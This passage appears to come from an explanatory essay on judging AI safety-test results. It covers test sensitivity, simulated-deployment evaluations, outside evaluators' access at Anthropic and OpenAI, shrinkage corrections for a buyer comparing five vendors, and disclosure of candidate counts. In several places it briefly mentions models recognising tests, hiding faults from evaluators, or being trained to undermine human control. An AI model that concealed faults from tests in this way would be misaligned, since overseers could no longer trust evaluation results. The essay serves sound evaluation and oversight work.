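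*Calibrating alignment evals* notes that a 97% pass rate is weaker evidence of safety if the test's sensitivity, the share of faults it detects, is 60% rather than 99%. In the example with 1,000 candidates, 4.5% of the models that pass would be bad at 60% sensitivity, compared with 0.1% at 99%. A developer can estimate sensitivity by deliberately building faults into some models and counting how many the test catches, although natural faults may be harder to find.

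Tests that resemble ordinary use are harder for a model to identify as tests. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, researchers at OpenAI took the beginnings of real conversations, let an unreleased model continue them and checked its replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. This predicted misbehaviour after release better than difficult prompts selected from real traffic did. The model classified the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones, and classified traditional tests correctly more often. The method also worked with public collections of conversations, so outside researchers could use it without a company's private data.

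Simulation is less suited to finding rare dangers. A replay of 10,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000. OpenAI itself presents traditional tests as the better choice for specific risks that rarely appear in normal traffic. Simulated tool use, such as web searches, also needs to be more realistic.

### Who can see the candidate pool?

Outsiders normally can't see the rejected candidates, but in late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI began to give some outside evaluators more access.

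Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report for their October paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

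The internal report contained evidence missing from the public one, but Anthropic staff still chose what to include. It did cover some models that outsiders never see. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's most capable model in July was an internal one called Model 2. A safety comparison of released models would therefore have left it out.

Since October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's tools and systems as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they also received company hardware and a place to work. People with such access are much better placed than outsiders to find out how many candidate models there were and why the company rejected the ones it didn't choose.

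Readers may still not see the evidence. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. It again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. A candidate count would help competitors far less, so there is less reason to redact it.

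OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments in November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. The terms vary. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people have four months to study models throughout training, testing and internal use, which should let them see how a model changed before release. They will examine, among other things, whether training encourages models to undermine human control.

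*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, starting in early December. Transluce's staff will review selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They will also have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce isn't allowed to publish results about internal-only models, so if one of those turned out to be a safer candidate that OpenAI had passed over, the public report couldn't include the comparison. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

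Apollo Research has proposed that outside assessors learn about the pool more directly by testing intermediate checkpoints, inspecting training data and reviewing a log of the developer's decisions, including what prompted each change to the training. The checkpoint tests could run during training, so they needn't delay a release. Apollo Research expects the log to be easier to share than the data because it reveals fewer secrets, but admits that nobody yet knows how many such changes to the training are too many.

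### A buyer with five finalists

Suppose a buyer shortlists five vendors' models by capability and then gives each model the same 200 private safety prompts. The shortlist doesn't bias the safety scores, because the buyer didn't consider safety when making it. But if the buyer then picks the model with the highest safety score, that score will tend to be too high.

The buyer can correct for this by moving every score towards the average, a method called shrinkage. The five scores in the table below average 92.8 and have a variance of 5.7. With 200 prompts, the standard error is 1.83 points, so sampling error accounts for 1.83², or 3.3, of that variance. The rest, about 41%, reflects real differences between the models. The best estimate for each model is therefore the average plus 41% of the difference between its score and the average.

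| Vendor | Measured safety | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| P | 96 | 94.1 |
| Q | 94 | 93.3 |
| R | 93 | 92.9 |
| S | 91 | 92.1 |
| T | 90 | 91.6 |

Vendor P still comes first, but its lead over Q has shrunk from 2 points to 0.8, and there is only about a 70% chance that P's model is safer than Q's. If Q is much cheaper, the buyer might reasonably choose it. If the same five scores had come from 2,000 prompts, P's estimate would be 95.8 and almost all of its lead would be real. Five models give only a rough idea of how much vendors differ, so the 41% is uncertain.

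Relying on scores published by the vendors would be riskier. If P were the top scorer among ten equally safe candidates on a test of this size, its score could be 2.8 points too high, which is more than its lead over Q. Vendors also use different prompts and graders. OpenAI warns that even scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones.

A buyer's requirements on price and openness can change which safety score applies. A buyer who saves money by running a model at lower effort needs a safety score measured at that setting. A buyer who insists on downloadable weights won't get the filters that the vendor runs on its own servers, so a score measured with those filters is too favourable. Narrowing the shortlist by price doesn't bias the safety scores of the remaining vendors, but their cheaper models may be more or less safe than the excluded ones.

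Eriksson and colleagues explain that under the EU AI Act, benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models are capable enough to pose systemic risks. Drafts of the accompanying code of practice also mention benchmarks as a way for providers of those models to assess the risks. Safety results may therefore become available mainly for models selected for their high capability. Eriksson and colleagues urge policymakers to examine benchmarks as critically as they examine the models.

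An agency that sets a pass mark on a public test gives vendors a reason to train their models to pass that test. The agency would learn more by keeping some prompts private and testing the model version it will receive.

### What developers should disclose

The most useful thing a developer can disclose about a safety test is how many candidates failed and whether those failures led to more training. In the example with 1,000 candidates, a reader who knew that the developer discarded every failure would put the chance of a bad model at 2.3%. If the reader knew instead that the developer retrained the failures until they passed, that estimate could rise to 10%. If the candidates were either all good or all bad, learning of a single earlier failure would raise the estimate from 2.3% to 27%.

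The test's sensitivity matters almost as much, as do any signs that the model recognised the test. A model that passes has a 0.1% chance of being bad if the test catches 99% of bad models, and a 10.5% chance if it catches none.

To interpret a published violation rate, readers most need to know how many candidates the developer compared on that test. The table shows the true rate that would typically produce a best score of 1.3% on 1,000 prompts if all the candidates were equally safe and their errors were independent.

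| Candidates compared on the safety test | Likely true violation rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 2.5% |

These are normally the largest corrections needed to account for luck. If the errors of ten candidates correlate at 0.9, the likely rate is only about 1.5%. Publishing every candidate's score would show how much the candidates differed, and publishing their results on each prompt would show how closely their errors were correlated.

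A developer that doesn't want to publish this can test the chosen model again on new prompts. If the new result is 2.1%, readers should use that figure and ignore the original 1.3%, because averaging the two would bring back part of the bias. But a new test of the same kind won't reveal a fault the model has learned to hide from such tests, so it can't replace information about retraining.

Finally, the developer should identify the exact version it tested, including the safeguards and effort setting. This takes almost no effort and reveals no secrets. In the example where violation rates move by half a point between checkpoints, confirming that the tested model is the released one reduces the standard error from 0.62 points to 0.36. Testing an earlier checkpoint on more prompts could not achieve the same reduction, because even an unlimited number of prompts would leave a standard error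 of 0.5 points.
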